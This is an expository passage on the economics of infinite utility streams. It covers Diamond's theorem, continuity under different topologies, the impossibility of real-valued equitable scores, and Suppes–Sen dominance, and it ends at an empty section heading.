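A stream with endlessly many good periods also gives a proof of Diamond's theorem that needs no representation. The version here simplifies a construction in Alcantud and Dubey (2016), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, who adapted it from Banerjee and Mitra. Let s begin with 0 and continue in blocks, each of which descends from 1 in equal steps:

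s = (0 | 1 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 | ...).

Let s⁺ be the same stream with 1 instead of 0 in the first period. By strong Pareto, the agent prefers s⁺ to s.

For each k, we can reorder s to form a stream rₖ. The 1 at the head of the kth block moves to the first period, the block's other entries each move one period earlier, and the 0 from the first period moves to the block's end. For k = 4, the block 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 becomes 3/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0. Finite anonymity makes the agent indifferent between rₖ and s. But rₖ differs from s⁺ only in the kth block, where each entry is lower by 1/k. As k grows, rₖ therefore approaches s⁺ in the sup norm, so by continuity the agent must prefer rₖ to s for large enough k, which contradicts the indifference.

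The reordering offsets the extra unit in the first period by taking 1/k from each of k later periods. The total loss in those periods is one unit whatever k is, but the sup norm of the loss is only 1/k. An agent who is patient and responds to every improvement cannot treat that loss as negligible merely because it is spread over many periods.

### Relaxing the other axioms

The direct proof does not assume that the agent can compare every pair of streams. So even an incomplete ranking cannot be sup-norm continuous if it satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

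Alcantud and Dubey did find an incomplete ranking that is continuous even in the product topology, satisfies strong Pareto and never prefers to bring a better outcome forward. It places x at least as high as y if the weighted total

x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + ... + kxₖ

is at least as large as the corresponding total for y at every k. But this ranking avoids impatience by staying silent. The stream (1, 0, 0, ...) leads at k = 1 and (0, 1, 0, ...) leads at every later k, so neither ranks above the other, and the same happens whenever two unequal entries change places. Alcantud and Dubey also proved that the conflict returns if the agent must be able to compare the two orders.

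Weakening Pareto does not help either. In *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity*, Estevan, Maura and Valero (2024) recount a theorem of Fleurbaey and Michel that sup-norm continuity and finite anonymity conflict even with weak Pareto, which requires a strict preference only when every period improves. Alcantud and Dubey's proof of a closely related result shows how reordering can seem to improve every period at once. The stream begins with the block 3/4, 1/2, 1/4, followed by the fifteen multiples of 1/16 between 0 and 1 in descending order, then the 63 multiples of 1/64, and so on. Swapping 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 with 13/16, 9/16 and 5/16 from the second block raises each of the first three periods by 1/16. When the second block is put back in descending order, none of its entries is more than 1/16 lower than before. Swaps with the third block can make up that loss and add a little more,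 leaving a smaller shortfall in the third block. Each stage is a finite reordering, so the agent is indifferent throughout, but the streams converge to one that is better than the original in every period.

Giving up transitivity allows slightly more. Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2007), in *Continuity and Egalitarianism in the Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, describe an agent who prefers one stream to another only if it is better by at least some fixed amount in every period, and who is otherwise indifferent. These preferences are complete, continuous and anonymous. But the agent is indifferent between (1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 2, 1, 1, ...), and between (1, 2, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...), while preferring (2, 2, 2, ...) to (1, 1, 1, ...). The agent is also indifferent to any improvement confined to a single period.

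Hara and colleagues also found that the conflict does not depend on anonymity. Suppose a planner never objects to a transfer from a better-off generation to a worse-off one. Starting from (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), such transfers can equalise the first hundred generations at about 0.02 each, or the first thousand at about 0.002. The streams approach (0, 0, 0, ...), which is worse than the original in every period, although the planner objected to none of the transfers. With a complete ranking, this attitude to transfers is therefore incompatible with weak Pareto and sup-norm continuity. If the planner favours such transfers, the incompatibility holds without any Pareto axiom. In these results, as in Diamond's, a benefit can be spread ever more thinly without making the stream worse according to the agent's preferences.

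### How much impatience follows

Diamond's theorem rules out exact neutrality between periods, but preferences that are not neutral could still favor waiting. According to Raut (1986), in *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces*, Diamond also introduced eventual impatience and showed that monotonic preferences that are continuous in the product topology must have it.

This follows from comparing two streams that match a fixed background stream except in the first period and period n. One has a better outcome a in the first period and a worse outcome b in period n, and the other has them swapped. As n grows, the effect of the outcome in period n vanishes, and in the limit the streams differ only in the first period. If strong Pareto holds, the agent must therefore prefer to have a first once n is large enough. The agent need not prefer the earlier of two neighbouring periods, though.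 For example, an agent who gives the first four periods weights of 1, 3, 2 and 1/2, and halves the weight in each period after that, prefers a reward in period 2 to the same reward in period 1, but prefers period 1 to any date after period 3.

Under the sup norm, the direct proof also establishes some impatience. Each swap leading from s to rₖ exchanges the 0 with a later, higher entry, and so brings a better outcome forward. If an agent with a complete ranking never preferred such a swap, s would be at least as good as every rₖ. But continuity and strong Pareto require the agent to prefer rₖ to s once k is large. So at some streams the agent must strictly prefer to have the better outcome earlier, which rules out a systematic preference for waiting as well as neutrality.

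The impatience can be very slight for isolated rewards. For example, the agent who values a stream by its best rearrangement could add a thousandth of the stream's ordinary discounted sum to that value. The resulting preferences are complete, continuous in the sup norm and strongly Paretian. A single reward of 1 is worth 1.001 if it comes at once and never less than 1 however late it comes, so the agent would give up at most about 0.1% of it to avoid a delay of any length.

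With this approach, impatience returns in full when good periods are plentiful. Improving the first period of (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) adds 0.001 to the value. If the one bad period is the hundredth instead, improving it adds only about 0.00000003. Neither improvement changes the value of the best rearrangement, so the whole increase comes from the discounted part.

### What counts as a small change

Under the product topology, an agent can disregard a reward of any size if it comes late enough. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026) made this precise in *Future-blindness and the product topology*. Suppose that an agent prefers x to y, and that someone offers to improve y from some date on. The improvement grows with the delay, as fast as one likes. The agent is eventually blind if, for every such schedule of offers, the agent still prefers x once the starting date is late enough. For example,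 an eventually blind agent who prefers 2 in every period to 1 in every period must still prefer it when the alternative is 1 for n periods and 1 + 10ⁿ in every period after that, for all sufficiently large n.

Andrade and colleagues proved that the product topology is the finest locally convex topology under which every continuous preference is eventually blind. A finer topology draws more distinctions between streams, so fewer sequences converge and more preferences are continuous. A topology is locally convex when closeness comes from measures of size that scale with the stream and obey the triangle inequality. Among locally convex topologies, product continuity is therefore the weakest continuity requirement that guarantees eventual blindness.

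An even cruder agent ignores everything after a fixed date N. Andrade and colleagues call this N-blindness and show that the corresponding topologies become finer as N increases but stay strictly coarser than the product topology. Moving the cut-off later therefore never makes the agent patient.

Ordinary discounting need not be this extreme. Suppose that the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that utility can rise without limit. After n periods of nothing, 2ⁿ in every later period is worth

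2ⁿ × (1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/2ⁿ⁺² + ...) = 1,

whatever n is. Compensation that doubles with each period of delay keeps pace with the discounting, so this agent is not eventually blind, and the discounted sum is not continuous in the product topology. It becomes continuous if one-period utility has an upper and a lower limit.

Brown and Lewis (1978) had studied a milder kind of neglect in *Myopic Economic Agents*, a discussion paper that was published in a journal in 1981. An agent is myopic if, whenever it prefers x to y, it still prefers x after y gains an improvement of fixed size from a sufficiently late date on. Every discounted sum with a constant β has this property, because the discounted value of a fixed gain shrinks to zero as its start is delayed. As Andrade and colleagues describe it, Brown and Lewis's main theorem shows that the Mackey topology is the finest locally convex topology in which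 every continuous preference is myopic.

The Mackey topology measures the distance between two streams by multiplying the gap in each period by a weight and taking the largest result. The weights must fade to zero, but they can do so arbitrarily slowly, and a sequence of streams converges if this distance goes to zero for every such choice of weights. When all utilities lie between 0 and 1, as in Diamond's theorem, the Mackey and product topologies coincide, because no gap can exceed 1 and so, for any choice of weights, only finitely many periods can matter at a given tolerance. Compensation can't grow without limit either, so the difference between myopia and eventual blindness disappears.

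Economists have a practical reason for assuming Mackey continuity. Truman Bewley used it in 1972 to prove that markets with infinitely many goods have an equilibrium, and Aloisio Araujo later showed that one cannot in general do without it. Raut's proof of a more general result uses two traders. In a simple version, both start with 1 unit of consumption in every period. One discounts, and the other cares only about the level of consumption in the very long run. The long-run trader can give up the consumption of period 1 without loss, and the discounting trader gains from receiving it. The same holds for every later period. An allocation that exhausts these gains must therefore leave the long-run trader with nothing in any period, but that trader would prefer to keep the original endowment, so no allocation is stable.

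This result is about markets and gives no reason to call the long-run trader's preferences incoherent. They do violate strong Pareto, because the trader is indifferent to changes in any single period. *Hyperopic topologies on l∞* studies such agents and identifies the largest locally convex topology under which every continuous preference is of this kind. Requiring continuity can therefore force preferences to neglect either the present or the future, depending on the topology.

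The sup norm builds in neither patience nor impatience. Economists sometimes describe it as the topology suited to patience because it treats a one-unit change at a distant date as being as large as a one-unit change today. But a discounted sum is also continuous in the sup norm, as is a ranking of streams by their worst period, which is neutral about timing. Sup-norm continuity therefore allows an agent to give weight to distant rewards but doesn't require it. If the agent's ranking is complete, adding even weak Pareto implies some impatience. The ranking by worst period stays neutral only because it violates weak Pareto. It ties (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) with (0, 0, 0, ...), although the first stream is better in every period.

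### A metric that patience can satisfy

The direct proof fails if the distance between two streams depends on the sum of the gaps instead of the largest one. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, studied when equal treatment of infinitely many generations is possible, and used the distance

min{1, |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + |x₃ − y₃| + ...}.

Taking 1/k from each of k periods is now a change of 1 for every k, so rₖ no longer approaches s⁺. The stream (ε, ε, ε, ...) is at distance 1 from (0, 0, 0, ...) for every positive ε, because the gaps add up to infinity. Svensson proved that under this metric some complete ranking satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

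The notions of closeness differ in which sequences of streams count as approaching (0, 0, 0, ...), and any sequence that counts under one row of the table also counts under every earlier row.

| Notion of closeness | Streams that approach (0, 0, 0, ...) | Is there a complete, continuous ranking with strong Pareto and finite anonymity? |
|---|---|---|
| Product topology | Gains of any size that start ever later | No |
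| Mackey topology | A fixed gain that starts ever later | No |
| Sup norm | Gains that shrink in every period, even if they last forever | No |
| Svensson's metric | Only gains whose total shrinks | Yes |

Banerjee and Mitra found exactly which distances, within a broad class, allow a continuous ranking to satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The distances in this class depend only on the size of the gap between two streams in each period. They do not fall when the gaps grow, do not rise when the gaps come later, and go to zero when the gaps in a fixed, finite set of periods do. As Alcantud and Dubey explain, a continuous ranking of this kind exists if and only if all streams of non-negative entries that add up to 1 are at least some fixed positive distance from (0, 0, 0, ...). Among the distances that meet this condition, Svensson's metric gives the coarsest topology.

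Estevan and colleagues point out that not every patient ranking is continuous, even when the test is passed. The agent who compares running totals prefers (1, 0, 0, ...) to (0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), whose total approaches 1 but never reaches it. If the single reward falls to 0.99, the other stream's total is higher from the eighth period on, and the preference reverses. The change is only 0.01 even by Svensson's measure, so this agent's preferences are discontinuous under his metric as well. An agent who treated the original pair as a tie, since both totals converge to 1, would avoid this reversal.

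Under Svensson's metric, repeatedly halving every entry of (1, 1, 1, ...) never brings the stream any closer to (0, 0, 0, ...). Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2006), in *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation of Infinite Utility*, show that this oddity is hard to avoid. A topology is no finer than the sup norm, and so falls under Diamond's theorem, if it meets two conditions. The first is that scaling a stream down to nothing brings it close to zero, as it must in any linear topology. The second is that a stream close to zero stays close when its entries shrink. A patient agent who wants continuity must therefore deny that making a permanent gain small in each period is enough to make it a small change.

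### Robustness or value judgement?

The main argument that rationality requires continuity is that nobody knows a stream exactly, and a preference seems a poor guide to choice if an undetectable mistake can reverse it. Koopmans defended the axiom on similar grounds, holding that a small change in a prospect should not drastically alter its place in the ranking.

The argument proves less than it seems to, because patience makes small recurring errors important even over long finite horizons. An agent who adds up T periods without discounting has continuous preferences, but must know each entry to within 1/T to be sure that recurring errors do not outweigh a single unit. For a thousand periods, that means knowing each entry to within a thousandth of a unit. The required precision increases without limit as the horizon lengthens, and no precision is enough over an infinite horizon. Few people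 would call an agent irrational for caring about the total of these errors.

Svensson drew the opposite lesson from the one Koopmans' defence suggests, writing that with infinitely many periods, continuity "also reflects a value judgement" (quoted by Andrade and colleagues). Diamond's setting supports this. Since the agent prefers (1, 0, 0, ...) to (0, 0, 0, ...), sup-norm continuity implies that it also prefers (1, 0, 0, ...) to (ε, ε, ε, ...) for some positive ε. One unit for one generation then outweighs a gain of ε for every generation. Someone may accept this, but it is a claim about how to weigh the interests of the few against those of the many. The gain cannot be dismissed as too small to notice, because the entries are utilities, and a gain that made no difference to anyone's life would be entered as zero.

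Svensson's alternative gives the patient agent little protection against error, however. Under his metric, a mistake is small only if its total over all time is small. Overestimating every generation's well-being by a millionth is therefore as large a mistake as confusing the best stream with the worst. The errors we are likely to make about an endless future affect infinitely many periods, and continuity in Svensson's sense does not protect against those.

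One can also make continuity too easy to satisfy. Estevan and colleagues identify the coarsest topology that makes a given ranking continuous, and show that a suitable topology always exists. They present this as a way to reconcile patience with continuity. But a notion of closeness derived from an agent's preferences can't test those preferences, since every agent would pass. Continuity is a real test only if there is some independent reason to regard certain streams as close. Lauwers (1997), in *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, argued that no topology on infinite streams is the natural one, and called the content of continuity "manipulable". He found that the product topology suits someone who wants effective methods, while the sup norm suits someone who cares about equity. Choosing between them already involves deciding how much the distant future should count.

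Continuity in the product topology guarantees a best option in many problems where a patient agent has none. For example, an agent may collect a single reward of 1 − 1/n at any date n, or never collect it. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, the best date is the fourth, when the reward has a discounted value of about 0.55. A patient agent who likes larger rewards always does better by waiting one more period, but waiting forever is the worst choice of all. As the collection date gets later, the reward streams converge to (0, 0, 0, ...) in the product topology, so an agent whose preferences are continuous in that topology must eventually lose interest in waiting. This is convenient for computing a plan, but as in Koopmans' growth models, the absence of a best option does not show that the ranking is mistaken. A patient agent needs a rule for when to stop, and continuity provides one only by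 giving late rewards less weight.

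## Can any real-valued score treat periods alike and reward every improvement?

Diamond's theorem assumes continuity, and an agent who regards that axiom as a value judgement can reject it. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, showed that no score (a real-valued representation W), even a discontinuous one, satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Rejecting continuity is therefore not enough if the agent also wants a score. The proof needs only two utility levels. The result extends to every larger set Y of levels, because a score for the larger set would also apply to the streams that use only two of its levels.

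### Too many gaps for the real line

Let the two levels be 0 and 1, and list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 in some order, for example

1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5, ...

For each real number z between 0 and 1, let x(z) be the stream that has a 1 in period n if the nth rational on the list is below z, and a 0 otherwise. Let y(z) be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. For z = 0.3 this gives

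x(0.3) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...)
y(0.3) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...).

By strong Pareto, W(x(z)) < W(y(z)).

Now take a larger number z′. The stream x(z′) has a 1 wherever x(z) has one, and infinitely many more, because infinitely many rationals lie between z and z′. If the period that y(z) improved is among the new ones, x(z′) is nowhere below y(z) and often above it, so strong Pareto gives W(y(z)) < W(x(z′)). Otherwise one swap is needed, as with z′ = 0.45:

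x(0.45) = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...).

Here y(0.3) is ahead in period 1 and x(0.45) in period 2. Swapping the first two entries of y(0.3) gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...), which has the same score by finite anonymity. The stream x(0.45) is nowhere below this one and is above it in period 7 and infinitely often after that. So in both cases

W(x(z)) < W(y(z)) < W(x(z′)) whenever z < z′.

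Every z therefore has its own interval, from W(x(z)) to W(y(z)), and no two of these intervals overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so we can assign a different rational to each z. But the real numbers between 0 and 1, unlike the rationals, cannot all be put in a list, so there are too few rationals for this and W cannot exist.

The agent must assign some value to the one improved period, but less than to any step up the chain from x(z) to x(z′), however small. A discounting agent does not face this constraint. With β = 1/2, raising the first entry of x(0.3) adds 1 to the discounted sum, whereas x(0.45) is worth only about 0.52 more than x(0.3), because its first additional reward comes in period 2. The intervals for 0.3 and 0.45 therefore overlap, so the counting argument does not apply.

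Restricting utility to the levels 0 and 1 gives the dictionary agent a score, x₁/3 + x₂/9 + x₃/27 + ..., because each reward outweighs all later ones combined. The patient agent still has no score under this restriction, although a patient ranking may exist without one.

### Impatience as a tie-breaker

Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero show in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* that the impossibility remains even if an agent may use earliness to break ties. They replace finite anonymity, which requires indifference between finite reorderings, with a weaker condition adapted from Zame: if x improves on y, then every finite reordering of x must score higher than every finite reordering of y. This condition does not rank (1, 0, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, ...), so the agent may prefer the first. But it still implies that x(0.45) scores higher than y(0.3), which is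 enough for the proof.

The slightly impatient agent from the discussion of Diamond's theorem, who adds a thousandth of the discounted sum to the value of a stream's best rearrangement, has a score and satisfies strong Pareto, so it must violate the weaker condition. Suppose all periods bring 1 except for a few that bring 0. The agent assigns about 10.00999 to a stream whose bad periods are the hundredth and the hundred-and-first, and 10.009 to a stream whose single bad period is the first. It accepts an extra bad period in exchange for delay, so its impatience does more than break ties.

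The result for the weaker condition also applies to an agent who compares running totals and prefers x to y if the total of x is strictly greater from some date on. A finite reordering leaves the running totals unchanged after some date, so these preferences meet the condition. They also satisfy strong Pareto, so no score can agree with all of them. Crespo and colleagues draw this conclusion for scores that satisfy finite anonymity, but their result on the weaker condition makes that restriction unnecessary.

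### Weakening the demand for improvement

An agent who keeps both a score and finite anonymity must give up strong Pareto. Economists have since worked out how much one must weaken it. Each axiom in the table applies when one stream is at least as good as another in every period, and requires the agent to strictly prefer the first stream if it is better in enough periods. The table lists the axioms from strongest to weakest.

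| Axiom | Periods that must improve | When a score with finite anonymity exists |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | At least one | Never, if Y has two or more levels |
| Infinite Pareto | Infinitely many | Never, if Y has two or more levels |
| Upper asymptotic Pareto | A set of positive upper density | Never, if Y has two or more levels |
| Lower asymptotic Pareto | A set of positive lower density | Exactly when Y is finite |
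| Density-one Pareto | A set of density one | Exactly when Y is finite |
| Almost weak Pareto | All but finitely many | Exactly when Y contains no copy of the integers |
| Weak Pareto | All | Exactly when Y contains no copy of the integers |

Crespo and colleagues proposed infinite Pareto because they thought strong Pareto too strict for an infinite society. They considered a single generation among infinitely many as negligible as a single trader in Robert Aumann's model of a market with a continuum of traders. That view is awkward for someone who wants to treat generations equally, since the same generation would count in full if history were finite. Even with the weaker axiom, no real-valued score can treat periods alike. To adapt the proof, choose a decreasing sequence of rationals that converges to z, and let y(z) add a 1 to x(z) in every period whose rational belongs to the sequence.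 Then y(z) improves on x(z) in infinitely many periods. Only finitely many terms of the sequence are as large as z′, so finitely many swaps bring y(z) below x(z′), with x(z′) still higher in infinitely many periods.

The asymptotic axioms depend on how common the improved periods are. The density of a set of periods is the limit of the share of the first n periods that belong to it. The even periods, for example, have density 1/2. For some sets, this limit does not exist. One such set contains period 2, periods 7 to 24, periods 121 to 720, and so on, with factorials as the boundaries. Its share is about 0.79 after 24 periods, 0.16 after 120, 0.86 after 720 and 0.12 after 5,040. The highs approach 1 and the lows approach 0, so the set has upper density 1 and lower density 0.

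Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, proved that upper asymptotic Pareto is still too strong. They assigned each rational on the list a whole block of periods instead of a single one. The nth block runs from just after period (n − 1)! to period n!, so it makes up a share of 1 − 1/n of all periods up to its end. Any infinite collection of such blocks therefore has upper density 1, and the proof for infinite Pareto works with blocks in place of single periods. The impossibility holds even if the agent has to respond only to improvements with upper density 1.

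### Averages, and why they need finitely many levels

The first positive result comes with lower density. Petri (2019), in *Asymptotic properties of welfare relations*, introduced lower asymptotic Pareto. For a finite Y, the score is the level below which the running average never falls for long:

W(x) = lim inf (x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₙ)/n.

When a stream's running average converges, W equals the long-run average. Reordering finitely many periods leaves the running total unchanged after some date, so W satisfies finite anonymity. Suppose one stream improves on another in a set of periods with lower density 1/10, and neighbouring levels of Y are at least 1 apart. The better stream's running average is then eventually higher by nearly 1/10 or more, and so is its score. This reasoning fails with upper density. A stream that equals 1 in the factorial blocks above and 0 elsewhere has a running average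 that keeps returning towards 0, so W gives it the same score as (0, 0, 0, ...).

If Y is infinite, improvements can become ever smaller. The long-run average is 0 for both (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) and (0, 0, 0, ...), so it misses the improvement in every period. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* proves that, for infinite Y, no real-valued score that treats periods alike can reward every improvement, even if it has to reward only those in which the improved periods have density one.

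Its proof uses a staircase. Let Y be {1, 2, 3, ...}, and consider a stream that climbs through 2, 3, 4, ... but drops back to 1 at certain factorial dates:

(2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 7, ...).

Remove the interruption in period 2 and let the climb run through it. The stream becomes

(2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, 7, 8, ...),

and every later entry has moved up a level, except for the remaining 1s, which are so rare that they have density zero. With infinitely many levels, one change can thus lift nearly the whole future. If the listed rationals determine which factorial dates are interruptions, the argument again produces uncountably many separate intervals. The same idea works with a descending staircase, and since every infinite set of numbers contains an ascending or a descending sequence, no infinite Y escapes.

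### When every period must improve

Under weak Pareto, whether a score exists depends on the arrangement of the levels in Y as well as their number. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* recounts two results that Basu and Mitra published in 2007. If Y is {1, 2, 3, ...}, the agent can score a stream by its lowest entry. If x is better than y in every period, then y is lower still at the date when x reaches its lowest entry, so x has the higher score. If Y contains the whole interval from 0 to 1, a stream need not have a lowest entry, and no score satisfies both weak Pareto and finite anonymity.

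Dubey and Mitra (2011) showed in *On equitable social welfare functions satisfying the Weak Pareto Axiom* that a score exists if and only if Y contains no subset ordered like the integers ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... Such a subset has neither a smallest nor a largest member. The levels 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... contain no such subset. Adding 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, ... creates one, since the levels then approach both 0 and 1 without reaching either. A score can still exist when levels approach a middle point from both sides. If they rise from 0 towards 1/2 and fall from 1 towards 1/2, every collection of them has a smallest or a largest member.

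To see why a copy of the integers rules out a score, label its levels ..., −2, −1, 1, 2, ... and return to the list of rationals. In x(z), let the periods whose rationals are below z receive 1, 2, 3, ... in turn, and let the others receive −1, −2, −3, ... in turn. Then let y(z) move the first negative period into the rising group:

x(0.6) = (1, 2, −1, 3, −2, 4, 5, −3, −4, ...)
y(0.6) = (1, 2, 3, 4, −1, 5, 6, −2, −3, ...).

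The first two entries of x(0.6) and y(0.6) are equal, and from period 3 on every entry of y(0.6) is higher. Reordering the first three entries of y(0.6) to (2, 3, 1) puts them all above the first three of x(0.6), which are (1, 2, −1). Weak Pareto and finite anonymity therefore require W(x(0.6)) < W(y(0.6)). For any z′ > z, infinitely many periods move from the falling group to the rising one, so after a suitable finite reordering x(z′) is above y(z) in every period, and W(y(z)) < W(x(z′)). The intervals from W(x(z)) to W(y(z)) are therefore disjoint, as before, and there are uncountably many of them, which is impossible because the real line can contain only countably many disjoint intervals of positive length.

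When Y contains no copy of the integers, a weighted average of a stream's greatest lower bound and least upper bound works, such as their midpoint. (If Y is unbounded, first compress it into the interval from 0 to 1, preserving the order of its levels.) Suppose that x is better than y in every period but has the same score. Then the two streams have the same lower bound and the same upper bound. The entries of x come arbitrarily close to the lower bound without reaching it, because each is above an entry of y. The entries of y come arbitrarily close to the upper bound without reaching it, because each is below an entry of x. The levels strictly between the bounds therefore have neither a smallest nor a largest member, so they contain a copy of the integers, which contradicts the assumption about Y.

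With Y = {1, 2, 3, ...}, the lowest-entry rule ties (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) with (1, 1, 1, ...), although the first stream is better in every period except one. The rule also violates stationarity, since it ties (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) with (1, 3, 3, 3, ...) but ranks (3, 3, 3, ...) above (2, 2, 2, ...) once the common first period is removed. Dubey and Laguzzi give a similar example against the weighted average.

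### Counting the worst periods

In October 2026 Dubey and Laguzzi removed both defects. They considered almost weak Pareto, which requires a strict preference when no period is worse and all but finitely many are better, and showed that it is possible for exactly the same sets Y as weak Pareto. For each of these sets, they constructed a score that also satisfies stationarity.

For Y = {1, 2, 3, ...}, the agent counts how often each level occurs. The stream with fewer 1s is better. If the numbers of 1s are equal, the stream with fewer 2s is better, and so on upwards. As soon as a level occurs infinitely often, the agent stops distinguishing and enters ∞ for that level and all higher ones. Four streams then have these counts:

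- (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) has the counts 1, ∞, ∞, ...
- (1, 1, 3, 3, ...) has the counts 2, 0, ∞, ...
- (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) has the counts ∞, ∞, ∞, ...
- (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) has the counts ∞, ∞, ∞, ...

The first stream ranks above the second because it has one 1 instead of two. The last two tie.

This ranking compares lists of counts one entry at a time, much like the dictionary rule. It has a real-valued representation, though dictionary rules often do not, because a countable set of benchmarks suffices. A benchmark is a list that begins with finitely many ordinary numbers and continues with ∞ forever. Suppose that stream x ranks above stream y and that their counts first differ at level k. The counts of x up to level k, followed by ∞ in every later place, form a benchmark. Stream x meets it because ∞ is the worst possible count, and y does not because it falls short at level k. The benchmarks can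 be numbered, so the agent can score a stream by adding 1/2 if it meets the first, 1/4 if it meets the second, 1/8 if it meets the third, and so on. The better stream always gets the higher total.

Almost weak Pareto holds because x has a lowest level, r, outside the exceptional periods. When x is at r in one of these other periods, y is below r. Only the exceptional periods of x can be below r, and y is at least as low in those. So y has more entries below r, and the first difference in the counts favours x. Stationarity holds because a common first period adds one to the same count in both streams, and an infinite count stays infinite. The counts don't depend on the order of the periods, so the agent is indifferent even to reorderings that move infinitely many periods. Strong Pareto rules out such indifference, since raising one entry of (1, 2, 1, 2, ...) from 1 to 2 yields a reordering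 of the same stream.

The streams in Basu and Mitra's proof do not lead to a contradiction here. If we write the two levels as 1 and 2, every x(z) and y(z) contains infinitely many 1s, and all these streams receive the same score.

### Where Koopmans' argument breaks

This agent is patient and stationary, and has a real-valued representation, which seems to be what Koopmans had ruled out. The case Y = {1, 2} shows how it is possible. If k is the number of 1s in a stream, the agent's preferences have the representation

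V = 1/(1 + k), with V = 0 if k is infinite.

V satisfies most of Koopmans' postulates. The best stream is (2, 2, 2, ...) and the worst is (1, 1, 1, ...). Replacing 2 by 1 in the first period of (2, 2, 2, ...) lowers V from 1 to 1/2, so V is sensitive. V is continuous in the sup norm because any two different streams are one unit apart. V also has a recursive form. If a stream has value v, putting a 2 in front of it leaves the value unchanged, and putting a 1 in front changes it to v/(1 + v).

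The postulate that fails requires the ranking of first-period alternatives not to depend on what follows. In the first period, 2 is better than 1 if 2, 2, 2, ... follows, but the two are equally good if 1, 1, 1, ... follows. Koopmans' proof of impatience compares (2, 1, 2, 1, ...) with (1, 2, 1, 2, ...) and relies on 2 being strictly better than 1 in the first period when either of these streams follows. Both streams contain infinitely many 1s and are worth 0, and the first period makes no difference when what follows is worth 0.

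The counting agent values a rise from 1 to 2 today only if the 1s eventually stop. This somewhat resembles the rankings of Asheim and colleagues, in which the present counts only if the future is better off. But the agent's version of this condition is hard to justify ethically. If utility can take more levels, a stream that brings 1,000 in every period except for a single 1 in each million periods ties with 1 forever. And because one additional 1 outweighs any number of gains at higher levels, (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) would rank above a stream that begins with two 1s and brings a million in every later period.

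With two levels the rule is much easier to defend. Take 2 as Ramsey's Bliss, and the number of 1s is the total shortfall from it. The agent then ranks streams with a finite shortfall exactly as Ramsey did, and puts all the others together at the bottom. Petri's average separates many of those others, and one can simply add the two scores:

lim inf (x₁ + ... + xₙ)/n + 1/(1 + k).

The sum satisfies finite anonymity and lower asymptotic Pareto, and it rewards even a single improvement when the stream has only finitely many 1s. It is also stationary. A stream with finitely many 1s has an average of 2, so it always ranks above a stream with infinitely many, for which the average is at most 2 and the sum's second term is 0. If both streams have finitely many 1s, the agent compares the numbers of 1s, and a common first period changes both numbers equally. If both have infinitely many, the agent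 compares the averages, which a common first period does not change. But the agent gives no credit for raising the entries of (1, 2, 1, 2, ...) to 2 in periods 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. Infinitely many periods improve, yet the average stays at 3/2 and infinitely many 1s remain. A different score could reward this change, but by the theorem of Crespo and colleagues, every score that satisfies finite anonymity must fail to reward some improvement of infinitely many periods.

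## Do complete patient rankings exist, and can one be written down?

An agent who keeps both strong Pareto and finite anonymity has no real-valued score, but might still have a complete ranking, as the dictionary agent does. Svensson proved that complete rankings satisfying both axioms exist. His proof gives no example, and later theorems show that, in a specific technical sense, nobody can give one.

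### Dominance after reordering

The two axioms settle some comparisons by themselves. For example, x = (0, 3, 1, 1, 1, ...) is lower than y = (2, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) in period 1 and higher in period 2. Swapping the first two entries of x gives (3, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...), which is higher than y in period 1 and equal to it afterwards. The agent is indifferent between x and the swapped stream and prefers the swapped stream to y, so the agent must prefer x to y.

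x dominates y after reordering if some finite reordering of x is at least as high as y in every period and higher in at least one. Economists call this relation the Suppes–Sen grading principle.

The relation is transitive. Suppose that a reordering of x is above y in this sense, and a reordering of y is above z. Applying the second reordering to both streams in the first comparison keeps the same entries paired, so x, reordered twice, is above the reordered y, which is above z. Two finite reorderings in a row make one finite reordering, so x dominates z.

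No stream dominates itself, even after a finite reordering. Such a reordering changes only the first N periods, for some N, and keeps their sum the same, so it cannot raise one entry without lowering another. Together with transitivity, this rules out cycles, because a cycle would make some stream dominate itself in this way. The argument requires the reordering to be finite, since moving infinitely many entries can improve a stream such as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

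Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004), in *The possibility of ordering infinite utility streams*, showed that a complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity exactly when it ranks one stream above another whenever some finite reordering of the first dominates the second, and ties every stream with its finite reorderings. A patient ranking therefore exists if the comparisons left open by these conditions can be filled in without creating a cycle.

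### Filling in the rest

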